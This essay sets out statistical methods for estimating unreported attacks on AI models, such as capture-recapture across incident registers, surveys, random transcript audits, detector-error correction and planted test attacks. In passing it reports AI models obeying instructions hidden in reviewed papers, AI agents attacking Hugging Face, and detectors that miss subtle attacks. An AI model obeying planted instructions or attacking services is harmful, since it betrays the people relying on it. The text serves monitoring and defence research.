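Crime statistics have a similar gap. Police records include only the crimes that reach the police, and criminologists call the rest the "dark figure" of crime. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes it as occurrences that some criteria would class as crime but that the statistics do not register. Critics had noticed the gap by the end of the nineteenth century. The encyclopedia article *Statistics* says they attributed it to "undetected, unreported, unacted upon, or unrecorded crime". These four causes resemble the four steps that an attack on a model has to pass before it is counted.

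One way to count unreported incidents is to ask victims directly. The US government has done this for crime since 1973, in a survey that separates crimes reported to the police from unreported ones, according to the Office of Justice Programs. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates from that year's survey that households suffered 13.1 million property crimes and that only 30% of these were reported to the police, compared with 48% of violent crimes.

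Unequal counting distorts crime statistics much as it distorts breach statistics. The police heard about 75% of car thefts but only 25% of other household thefts. Leaving burglary aside, car thefts were about 7% of the thefts in the survey but would be 19% of those known to the police. Because the survey measures both reporting rates, a statistician can correct for the difference.

Statisticians can also work from existing lists of known cases, without interviewing anyone, if the lists overlap.

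### Estimating a total from two lists

The method is called capture–recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains it through biologists counting a species. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have tags, the first group was probably about a fifth of the whole population.

Suppose that one register lists 40 attacks on AI models in a given year, another lists 30, and 6 attacks are on both. Six out of 30 is a fifth. If the second register is a fair sample of all attacks, the first register's 40 are also about a fifth of the total, which is therefore about 200. With n₁ and n₂ as the lengths of the lists and m as the overlap:

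estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

This version tends to run high when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when there is none, because nobody can divide by zero. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017), a study of websites on an anonymity network, uses Chapman's correction for this reason:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31 / 7 − 1 ≈ 181

The two registers contain 64 different attacks between them, so about 117 would be missing from both. The estimate is very imprecise. The usual error formula gives a 95% range of roughly 80 to 280 for the total, and in the simple version of the estimate, one more match would lower the total from 200 to 171.

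### What happens when the assumptions fail

The calculation works only if both lists draw from the same fixed population of attacks, the lists are compiled independently, every attack has an equal chance of being listed, and attacks are matched correctly between the lists. AI incident registers have trouble meeting each of these conditions.

The reports and surveys don't cover the same population. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiled 487 public records of incidents involving AI agents. Of these, 285 were reports of vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, and only five of the 285 involved real harm. For example, the registry includes EchoLeak but marks it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. A register that accepted only harmful incidents would leave out nearly all of these 285 records, and the lack of overlap would wrongly suggest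 many undiscovered attacks. Comparing a list for 2025 with one for 2026 would cause the same error.

The lists are also not independent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both aggregate news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) makes a similar point about the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public repository. One newspaper article can therefore put an attack on all three lists. But companies that share incidents confidentially with MITRE may have kept them out of the news, which would make the confidential list overlap less with the public ones than if the lists were independent.

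Matching reports of AI incidents is harder than matching tagged animals. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database relies on manual curation, including to decide whether a new report belongs to an existing incident. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source. They looked for shared identifiers, quotations, dates and similar titles, reviewed every proposed match by hand, and merged 115 duplicates.

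Even correctly matched entries may cover very different numbers of cases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 12 matching entries for 2025, estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

The table shows how some of these failures would change the simple estimate if the true total were 200.

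| What goes wrong | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The second register adds 10 demonstrations that the first excludes | 40 × 40 / 6 | 267, too high |
| The second register copies 12 more entries from the first | 40 × 42 / 18 | 93, too low |
| Three victims who told the first register don't tell the second | 40 × 27 / 3 | 360, too high |
| Editors miss two of the six matches | 40 × 30 / 4 | 300, too high |
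| Editors wrongly match two unrelated pairs | 40 × 30 / 8 | 150, too low |

Unequal chances of being listed can distort the estimate more than any of these. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations. Mengesha and colleagues add that these databases favour sudden, dramatic events over diffuse harm. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, of which 100 are conspicuous. Two registers each independently list 30% of the conspicuous attacks and 1% of the others, so each has 39 entries. They share about nine, nearly all conspicuous. The estimate is 39 × 39 / 9.09, or about 167, which misses about 833 of the attacks.

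This error arises because both registers are more likely to include the same attacks. If one list were a random sample, the estimate would be about right on average, however selective the other list was. The random audit of closed fraud cases suggested earlier could therefore be a much better second list than another news-based register.

Some of these failures raise the estimate and others lower it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. For public AI registers, the most important are probably the shared news sources and the overrepresentation of conspicuous cases, so an estimate based on these registers is more likely to be too low than too high.

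### Attacks that no list could contain

Overlap between registers of AI incidents cannot be used to estimate attacks that have no chance of entering any register. The attack that cost the fictional manufacturer $40,000 is one example, as long as the company treats it as an ordinary false invoice. In the earlier invented example, attackers manipulated models 3,000 times, and victims traced only 300 of the attacks to a model. If registers can list only traced attacks, even a perfect capture–recapture estimate would be 300.

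A similar limit applies to estimates of migrant deaths at sea. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) models how many fatal incidents several reporting systems all missed, based on which systems reported the known ones. A boat that sank without survivors or witnesses might have had no chance of appearing in any of those systems. The model can estimate such cases only by assuming that they resemble reported incidents.

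### Lower bounds and longer sets of lists

Chao's lower bound, named after the statistician Anne Chao, accepts that some attacks are harder to find than others and estimates only a minimum. It needs the number of attacks that appear on exactly one list (f₁) and on exactly two (f₂). With t lists:

attacks on no list ≥ ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If every attack had the same chance of entering each list, and the lists were independent, the two sides of the formula would be equal on average. When the chances vary, hard-to-find attacks are more likely to be missing from every list, so the true number is larger than the formula gives. If many attacks appear on only one list and few appear on two, that suggests many others appear on none.

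For example, suppose that five registers contain 100 different attacks, with 70 on only one register and 20 on exactly two. At least 0.8 × 70² / 40 = 98 attacks are then missing, for a total of at least 198. If registers copy from each other, some attacks that only one of them found will appear on two, which lowers the bound and leaves it valid but less useful. Failing to match reports of the same attack is more dangerous because it raises the bound. If editors missed five of the 20 matches, each of those attacks would be counted as two, giving 80 attacks on one register and 15 on two, and the supposed minimum would rise to 276. The supposed minimum can also exceed the true total if registers overlap too little because they specialise in different kinds of attack.

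With three or more lists, statisticians can use models that allow for some copying between lists. Epidemiologists have long used such models, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites a three-source study of cases a cancer registry missed. But the estimate can change a great deal with the choice of model. Suppose that registers A, B and C contain 104 attacks between them: 30 only on A, 20 only on B, 25 only on C, 15 only on A and B, 5 only on A and C, 5 only on B and C, and 4 on all three.

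| Assumption | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| A and B are independent (ignoring C) | 125 |
| A and B may copy each other, but C is independent of both | 220 |
| Any two may be linked, and the link is equally strong whether or not the third lists the attack | 264 |

A statistician can check how well a model fits the 104 known attacks, but cannot use the data to check whether the assumption holds for attacks on none of the lists, which are the ones being estimated.

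### Has anyone tried this on cyberattacks?

*Risky Business* (2019), a study of how to assess companies' security from outside, mentions that researchers have used capture–recapture to estimate the size of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). It gives no figures, but proposes using the method to improve its own counts. The method suits botnets fairly well because a hijacked computer can make contact repeatedly and has an address that researchers can match, although addresses change.

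No published capture–recapture estimate for attacks on AI models appears to exist, though a hypothetical one could be calculated from Kumar and colleagues' figures. Suppose that each of their 115 duplicates was the second report of a separate event, and that the two reports came from different kinds of source among the 17 they used. Then 372 events appeared once and 115 appeared twice, and Chao's formula would give a minimum total of about 1,050, including some 570 that nobody had found. If some events appeared three or more times, the figure would be higher.

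That number is unreliable, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly reject this kind of inference because their sources overlap and are not random samples. They say that duplicates "cannot reveal how many events were never disclosed or never found". Also, only 110 of the 487 records concern attacks or attempts observed in the wild, and some of those exploited conventional flaws.

### What a survey adds

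Unlike a register, a survey can find incidents that a company has noticed but told nobody about. In the invented example, the statistics correctly counted only 60 of the 300 attacks that victims had traced to a model. A survey in which every victim answered honestly would find all 300, raising the counted share from 2% to 10%.

A survey that asked companies only about known attacks on AI would miss the attacks they hadn't noticed. In a textbook list of reasons why people don't report crimes, Sanchez and McLean begin with victims who don't know a crime occurred, and interviewing those victims won't reveal the crime. The US crime survey leaves out murder because it relies on interviews with victims. A company whose AI assistant misled it can still be interviewed, but if nobody noticed, it will say that nothing happened. The "don't know" answers from 8% of the companies in IBM's 2025 survey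 are therefore useful.

### How a few answers can dominate

Surveys also count attacks that never happened. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that this makes most estimates of cybercrime losses worthless. If a crime affects 1% of people and another 1% habitually lie, as many as half of the reported cases may be invented. A larger sample doesn't help, because it contains more liars as well as more victims.

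Companies can wrongly report an attack in a survey without lying. Someone might hear "attack on an AI system" and think of a phishing email that a criminal wrote with AI. Suppose that one company in a thousand knows it has suffered model-level exploitation, and that 1% of the others wrongly say yes. Then about 1.1% of all companies answer yes, and ten out of eleven of those answers are wrong. Meanwhile, victims that noticed nothing answer no. The two errors push the survey's estimate in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out, because they have different causes and could easily differ in size by a factor of ten.

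Estimates of money lost are even more sensitive to individual answers. Florêncio and Herley calculate that in a survey of 1,000 people, scaled up to a population of 200 million, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. Understated losses can't offset an exaggeration that large, because a reported loss can't be less than zero. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers out of nearly 5,000 that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

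The choice of who responds matters too. When a crime is rare, the survey's estimate is approximately:

estimated rate = true rate × (response rate of victims / response rate of others)

If victims are five times as likely as others to answer a survey, perhaps because they are angry, the crime looks five times as common as it is. Companies embarrassed by an attack might be less likely to answer, which would make attacks look rarer. Even the US crime survey now misses many people. CBS News reports that only 53% of eligible households completed interviews in 2025.

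Florêncio and Herley conclude that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the cybercrime surveys they examined. Shostack, a security author they cite in support, agreed with much of this but suggested a small exception for some kinds of survey. Florêncio and Herley's objection is strongest for estimates of total losses. A question about whether something happened counts each respondent at most once, so a single extreme answer can't dominate the result, but false yeses can still outnumber true ones when the event is rare.

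### Questions that would work better

A useful survey would ask companies about facts they can check and leave the classification to trained coders. The US crime survey similarly uses screening questions followed by a detailed report on each incident. The questions below would suit a survey of companies.

| Question | Why ask it? |
|---|---|
| Do any of your AI systems read text from outside the company, and can they send data or move money? | Identifies who could have suffered an attack |
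| Do you keep the full text of what these systems read and wrote, and for how long? | Shows whether an attack could have been traced |
| Has anyone searched those records for attacks in the past six months? | Separates "we looked and found none" from "we never looked" |
| Did you have a wrong payment, leak or decision in that period that you couldn't fully explain, and had an AI system handled any of the material? | Reaches losses that nobody has traced to a model |
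| For each suspected attack, what did the text say, who found it, and what happened next? | Lets coders reject misunderstandings and inventions |
| Whom did you tell? | Gives a reporting rate, and allows matching with other lists |

In the invented example, the question about unexplained losses could capture the 300 attacks that victims noticed but never connected with a model, as well as the 300 traced attacks. It would also capture many ordinary mistakes, so coders would need to see the surviving documents before counting anything as an attack.

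A survey's wording can change its results considerably. In 2024 the US government randomly gave half of its crime survey sample a new questionnaire, with shorter and more specific questions to help people remember incidents. The old version produced a rate of 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households. A Stateline report republished by the Good Men Project gives 138.0 for 2024, apparently from the new version. Part of the difference is probably a change of definition, since the new total seems to include vandalism, and the government warns against comparing the two directly. A survey of AI attacks could split its sample in the same way from the start to measure how much its wording affects the answers.

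Asking whether a company could have detected an attack also changes how to read the result. Suppose that 1,000 companies respond, that only 100 of them keep and search the necessary records, and that 8 of those 100 found an attack. Those 8 are 0.8% of all respondents, which a headline might report as the share of companies attacked, but 8% of the companies able to tell. The 8% may not apply to the other 900 companies, because the 100 may be larger or more attractive to criminals. The true share could be anywhere from 0.8%, if none of the 900 was attacked, to 90.8%, if all of them were. More interviews of the same kind would hardly narrow that range, because it comes from companies that cannot tell whether they were attacked. Narrowing it would require examining what those companies' AI systems had read and done.

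## Can sampling and testing AI traffic reveal the uncounted attacks?

The most direct way to find out what AI systems have read and done is to have experts read transcripts of randomly chosen sessions. Registers and surveys mostly contain attacks that somebody noticed, but a random sample also includes unnoticed ones, in proportion to how often they occur.

### Reading sessions at random

An AI provider, or a company that runs its own assistant, could have experts read a random sample of its stored sessions. Suppose they read 30,000 sessions and find no attacks. As with a detector that makes no mistakes, the upper limit on the attack rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of sessions checked, so attacks could still make up 1 session in 10,000. If the service handled 100 million sessions that year, there could have been 10,000 attacks.

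At ten minutes a session, one person would take about two and a half years to read 30,000 sessions. According to *SCARCE* (2026), a study of how to estimate the frequency of rare jailbreaks, measuring rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 1 million to 10 million samples. The rate in the earlier example, ten attacks per million sessions, is 1 in 100,000, so one person would have to read 10 million sessions, which would take more than 800 years.

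Sampling suspicious sessions more heavily, then correcting for this afterwards, can find more attacks for the same effort. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this daily to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. A risk score makes some posts more likely to be sampled, but each sampled post is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the score doesn't bias the estimate. A language model labels the posts at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports alone would be a poor guide.

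An invented example shows that weighted sampling measures the attacks a detector marks as suspicious much better than the ones it misses. Of 100 million sessions, the detector marks 1 million as suspicious. These contain 9,000 attacks, and the other 99 million sessions contain 1,000. Experts read 15,000 sessions from each group. In the suspicious group they should find about 135 attacks, and since each session they read stands for about 67, their estimate should be close to the true 9,000. In the other group they will probably find none, which leaves an upper limit of 19,800 attacks, far above the true 1,000.

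Providers can already estimate how often rare events occur in their own traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives an initial estimate that 0.01% of messages, and 0.07% of users active in a given week, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI says these conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are so rare. If ten in every million messages were attacks, they would be ten times rarer than the messages in OpenAI's estimate, and attackers would often be trying to hide them.

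Random selection also doesn't reveal attacks that the experts overlook. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. It then adjusts for what its examiners missed, which raises its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The adjustment makes up nearly half of the final figure, and GAO criticised the IRS for not having analysed its causes. Experts reading AI transcripts could miss just as much. If they recognised only half of the attacks, the upper limit from 30,000 apparently clean sessions would double to 1 in 5,000.

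Audit results also go out of date. The IRS based its projections for 2022 largely on audits of tax years 2014 to 2016, which may be acceptable because the tax gap has stayed fairly stable relative to the economy. An audit of AI sessions could be out of date within months, once the provider has replaced the model and attackers have changed the text they use.

### Correcting a detector's count

A detector can read every session, but when attacks are rare most of its alarms are false. A statistician who knows how often it errs can work backwards from the share of sessions it flags. That share consists of the attacks it catches and the harmless sessions it flags by mistake:

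flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Medical statisticians use it to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect.

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

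The earlier example had ten attacks per million requests and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The detector flagged about 1,009 requests per million, and the formula correctly converts that number back into ten attacks. The next table keeps the 1,009 flagged requests and changes only the specificity the statistician assumes.

| Believed specificity | Estimated attacks per million |
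|---|---|
| 99.89% | −101 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 10 |
| 99.901% | 21 |
| 99.91% | 121 |

Underestimating the detector's false-alarm rate by 0.01 percentage points makes attacks look twelve times as common as they are, and overestimating it by the same amount gives a negative number of attacks. An error of that size is hard to rule out, because even a test on 384,000 sessions known to be harmless leaves a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to ten alarms per million, which is equal to the prevalence, would take about 38 million such sessions. An error in the detector's sensitivity matters much less. A statistician who wrongly believed it was 80% would estimate 11 attacks per million instead of 10.

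*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. Researchers often replace a negative result with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study where a model judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points. The researchers estimated the specificity from just 94 pairs, which can be enough for something common but would be far too few for attacks at ten per million. Replacing negatives with zero also raises the average across many services, because the underestimates no longer fully offset the overestimates.

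A detector with low sensitivity also makes the correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that uncertainty can grow sharply when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If a detector catches only 10% of attacks, the formula multiplies any error in the flagged share by about ten.

The correction also assumes that error rates are the same in testing and real use, which may not be true. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. Suppose a company measures the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs, then applies the formula to traffic where a tenth of the runs are of the difficult kind. Assuming the detector catches 80% of attacks, the company would conclude that about 4% of its runs were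 attacks even if there were none. Dobi and colleagues' remedy is to measure the error rates on a random sample of the same traffic, but people would then have to read that sample.

A correction formula cannot estimate the number of missed attacks when the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated quality check on an AI assistant that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. These were ordinary defects, not attacks, but the formula would return zero or less for any number of them. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the check had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the software that decided what to flag never read those notes.

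Registers of AI incidents have a similar problem when software sorts the entries. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier that assigned AI incidents to categories. Between 13% and 93% of its assignments were correct, depending on the category. The classifier was poor at distinguishing injections from cases where a model revealed its hidden instructions, so a count of either, corrected for its errors, would be quite uncertain.

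A company can avoid the specificity problem by having a person check every alarm. In the example, this takes 168 hours per million requests and finds nine real attacks. Dividing nine by the detector's 90% sensitivity gives an estimate of ten attacks, without using the false-alarm rate. This works only if the person can recognise a real attack and the company knows what share of attacks the detector catches.

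### Planting test attacks

One way to measure that share is to plant attacks and see how many the monitoring finds. Suppose that a security team secretly sends 50 harmless test attacks to its company's AI assistant, using dummy accounts so that nobody loses anything. The monitoring catches 10 of them, and in the same period it catches 6 real attacks. If it catches the same share of both, then:

real attacks = planted attacks × real attacks found / planted attacks found = 50 × 6 / 10 = 30

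The monitoring has therefore missed about 24 attacks. Chance alone makes this estimate rough. Catching 10 out of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate from 11% to 33%, which would put the total between about 18 and 53. That range does not account for chance in the count of six detected attacks.

The method comes from software testing. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, traces it to a 1972 IBM report by Harlan Mills, who had one member of a test team insert known faults into a program and the others look for faults. If they found 70 of 100 inserted faults, they had probably also found about 70% of the program's own. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, also credits Mills and describes the method as borrowed from counts of fish and other animals. Capture–recapture has the same origin, but with seeding the tester knows exactly how many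 inserted faults are in the program.

The main difficulty, according to Pfleeger, is that inserted faults should resemble real ones, but testers don't know what the real ones are like until they have found them. She suggests copying faults from similar past projects. For attacks on models, that would mean copying attacks that defenders have already caught, which tend to be crude.

The detector in the earlier example catches 90% of crude attacks and 10% of subtle ones. If a company receives 50 of each, its monitoring catches 50 in all, and the team's estimate depends on which kind of attack it plants as a test.

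| What the team plants | Planted attacks caught | Estimated real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 crude attacks | 45 | 56 |
| 25 of each | 25 | 100 (correct) |
| 50 subtle attacks | 5 | 500 |

The team could get the right answer without knowing the mix of crude and subtle attacks by estimating each kind separately. It caught 45 crude attacks at a 90% detection rate, which implies a total of 50, and 5 subtle attacks at a 10% rate, which also implies 50. The Air Force report describes models of this type, which require the tester to assign each error found to a level of difficulty. These models cannot account for kinds of attack that nobody on the team has thought of.

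The organisers of the ICML conference hid instructions in submitted papers to catch AI-written reviews, a real case of planted text with a measured success rate. Agarwal and colleagues report that in tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. The organisers caught 795 reviews. Dividing by 0.8 would put the total, including those missed, at about 990.

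That correction is probably too small. The tests measured only whether models obeyed, but reviewers could also have removed the phrases, since the method was public for almost the entire review period. If half of the reviewers removed or reworded them, the detection rate would be 40% and the true number about 2,000. A planted test on an AI assistant should therefore cover every step that leads to the count, including whether an analyst opens the alarm and records it correctly.

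### Searching old records with new knowledge

Once defenders learn about a new kind of attack, they can search earlier records for it. Bilge and Dumitras (2012) did this in *Before We Knew It* for zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws that are not yet public. They used records from Symantec, the security company where they worked, of which program files consenting customers had downloaded. The records covered 11 million computers and about 300 million different files over four years.

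Bilge and Dumitras started with a list of publicly known flaws and identified the malicious files that exploited each one. They then searched the download records for those files. If a file had appeared on somebody's computer before the flaw became public, attackers must have already known about the flaw. The search found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been zero-days. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest had lasted about 30 months. Bilge and Dumitras treat these durations as lower bounds because the records began only in February 2008.

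Random sampling would have missed most of these attacks. Attackers used one of the flaws against only 12 of the 11 million computers, so a random sample of 30,000 computers would have had about a 3% chance of including one of the 12. A search can check every record because the people running it know what to look for.

The search still missed 24 flaws that Symantec's analysts knew attackers had used. Some of those attacks came through websites or were hidden in documents, which the download records didn't cover. In others, the attackers altered the file for each victim, so the copies no longer matched. The search found 18 flaws, including 7 of the 31 known flaws in the paper's total, so the formula for two overlapping lists gives 18 × 31 / 7, or about 80 zero-day flaws. The paper's yearly figures add up to 43 known flaws, not 31, which would raise the estimate to about 110. Both estimates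 are rough because the search and the analysts were probably good at finding different kinds of attack.

Attacks on models would be harder to search for than malicious program files. A file's digital fingerprint stays the same until somebody changes the file, but an attacker can easily reword a planted instruction for every victim. A search would therefore have to run a newer detector over old text, and most of the alarms would again be false. It would work best for attacks with a distinctive feature, such as invisible text or a particular web address that the model was told to send data to.

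A company can also test only the transcripts it still has. If attacks on models went unrecognised for an average of 312 days, as the zero-days did, the formula used earlier for log retention implies that a company that kept transcripts for 180 days would still have the records for about 44% of the attacks it eventually recognised. With 30 days, it would have them for 9%. AI companies that kept their own agents' transcripts could search them quickly in 2026, as Anthropic did, but many of their customers have no equivalent.

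Some evidence may survive outside the AI system. The fictional manufacturer that lost $40,000 probably keeps its email for years, even if the assistant's summary is gone after a month. It could search its old messages for text hidden from human readers, and if it found an instruction to describe new bank details as verified, it could check whether anyone had paid that account. The search would count attempted attacks, whether or not they had worked. Symantec's data had the same limit, because it showed that a malicious file was on a computer but not that the file had run.

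### Multiplying attempts by success rates

Someone with no access to transcripts can still build an exposure model, which estimates the number of successful attacks from its components:

successful attacks = exposed systems × attempts per system × success rate

Risk analysts have used this approach for ordinary hacking. In the FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) framework, the frequency of losses depends on how often attackers try and how vulnerable the target is. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) applies it to the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. Across 10,000 simulated outcomes, the average loss was $92.58 million, and 95% of losses were below $122.03 million. That range is fairly narrow, but the model was calibrated against an incident that had already happened. Nobody has a well-documented set of losses from manipulated AI assistants with which to calibrate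 a similar model.

The alternative is to ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models criminals who use AI as a tool, and multiplies similar factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm that results. It draws values at random from each expert's estimates and pools the results, so disagreement among the experts widens the final range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a template for recording the minimum plausible success rate, the maximum plausible rate and a best estimate.

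Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their ranges. The figures in this example are invented, but the success rates are of the same order of magnitude as those from the agent competition and the web scan described earlier.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that read outside text and can act on it | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Attempts per system in a year | 1 | 100 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.1% | 10% |
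| Successful attacks in a year | 100 | 10 million |

The three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and is independent of the others, the combined 95% range runs from about 1,000 to 1 million. But the errors may well be linked. An expert who overestimates how interested criminals are in AI assistants might also overestimate how good criminals are at attacking them, which would bring the combined range closer to the one in the table.

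Even if more testing established the exact success rate, the top of the 95% range would still be about 170 times the bottom, down from 1,000 times. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the number of attempts, which laboratory tests cannot measure. An exposure model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure next than for producing a total, though it does include attacks that leave no trace, which methods based on records cannot.

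### Who could get the data

All of these methods except exposure models depend on data held by AI providers and their customers. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) says that, as far as its authors know, no public dataset of AI traffic labels each transaction as harmless or hostile. It argues that providers have strong reasons not to release one, because the data would show how many attacks had got through, could expose the provider to legal claims, and would show attackers which patterns trigger detection. Collecting enough examples could also take years. If one transaction in 10,000 were an attack, finding 1,000 attacks would require scanning 10 million transactions, which would take ten years for a company whose assistant handles a million a year.

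Publishing only a percentage would avoid some of these problems, but companies hesitate to do even that. Pinterest keeps its absolute figures for sensitive content confidential and reports relative changes instead.

Privacy is a more sympathetic reason for refusing access. At ten attacks per million sessions, an expert would read the conversations of nearly 100,000 innocent users for every attack found. A provider could ask for consent, as Symantec did, but the customers who agree may differ from those who refuse. Bilge and Dumitras acknowledge that people who install anti-virus software might be more careful than others. Law firms and hospitals might be among the first to refuse, and their AI assistants may read some of the most valuable information.

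However, an outside auditor doesn't always need to read other people's conversations. The table shows what each method requires and how an auditor might take part. The last column lists suggestions, not existing arrangements.

| Method | What it requires | Who has it | What an outside auditor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A complete list of sessions, with full transcripts | Provider or operator | Draw the sample and recheck part of the reading |
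| Correction for detector error | The flagged share, and error rates from the same traffic | Whoever runs the detector | Check some flagged and some unflagged sessions |
| Planted test attacks | Monitoring staff who don't know about the test | Provider or operator | Attack its own accounts and ask which attempts the monitoring caught |
| Retrospective search | Old text, emails or files | Operator, sometimes the provider | Supply the detector and receive only totals |
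| Exposure model | Estimates of attempts, success rates and exposed systems | Partly public | Build the model without help |

A provider that chose which sessions an auditor saw could leave out the embarrassing ones without altering any transcripts. The IRS avoids this problem because it can select a tax return without asking the taxpayer. OpenAI chose the dates for the outside investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so that investigation, however thorough, could not serve as a random audit.

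Planted attacks intrude least on privacy, because the auditor writes every message and owns the accounts that receive them. The provider would only have to say which of the auditor's messages it had flagged. But to estimate the number of real attacks, the auditor would also need to know how many the provider's staff had confirmed, which is the figure the provider has most reason to withhold. A provider that recognised the auditor's accounts could watch them more closely than the rest, so the auditor would need accounts that looked like ordinary customers' accounts.
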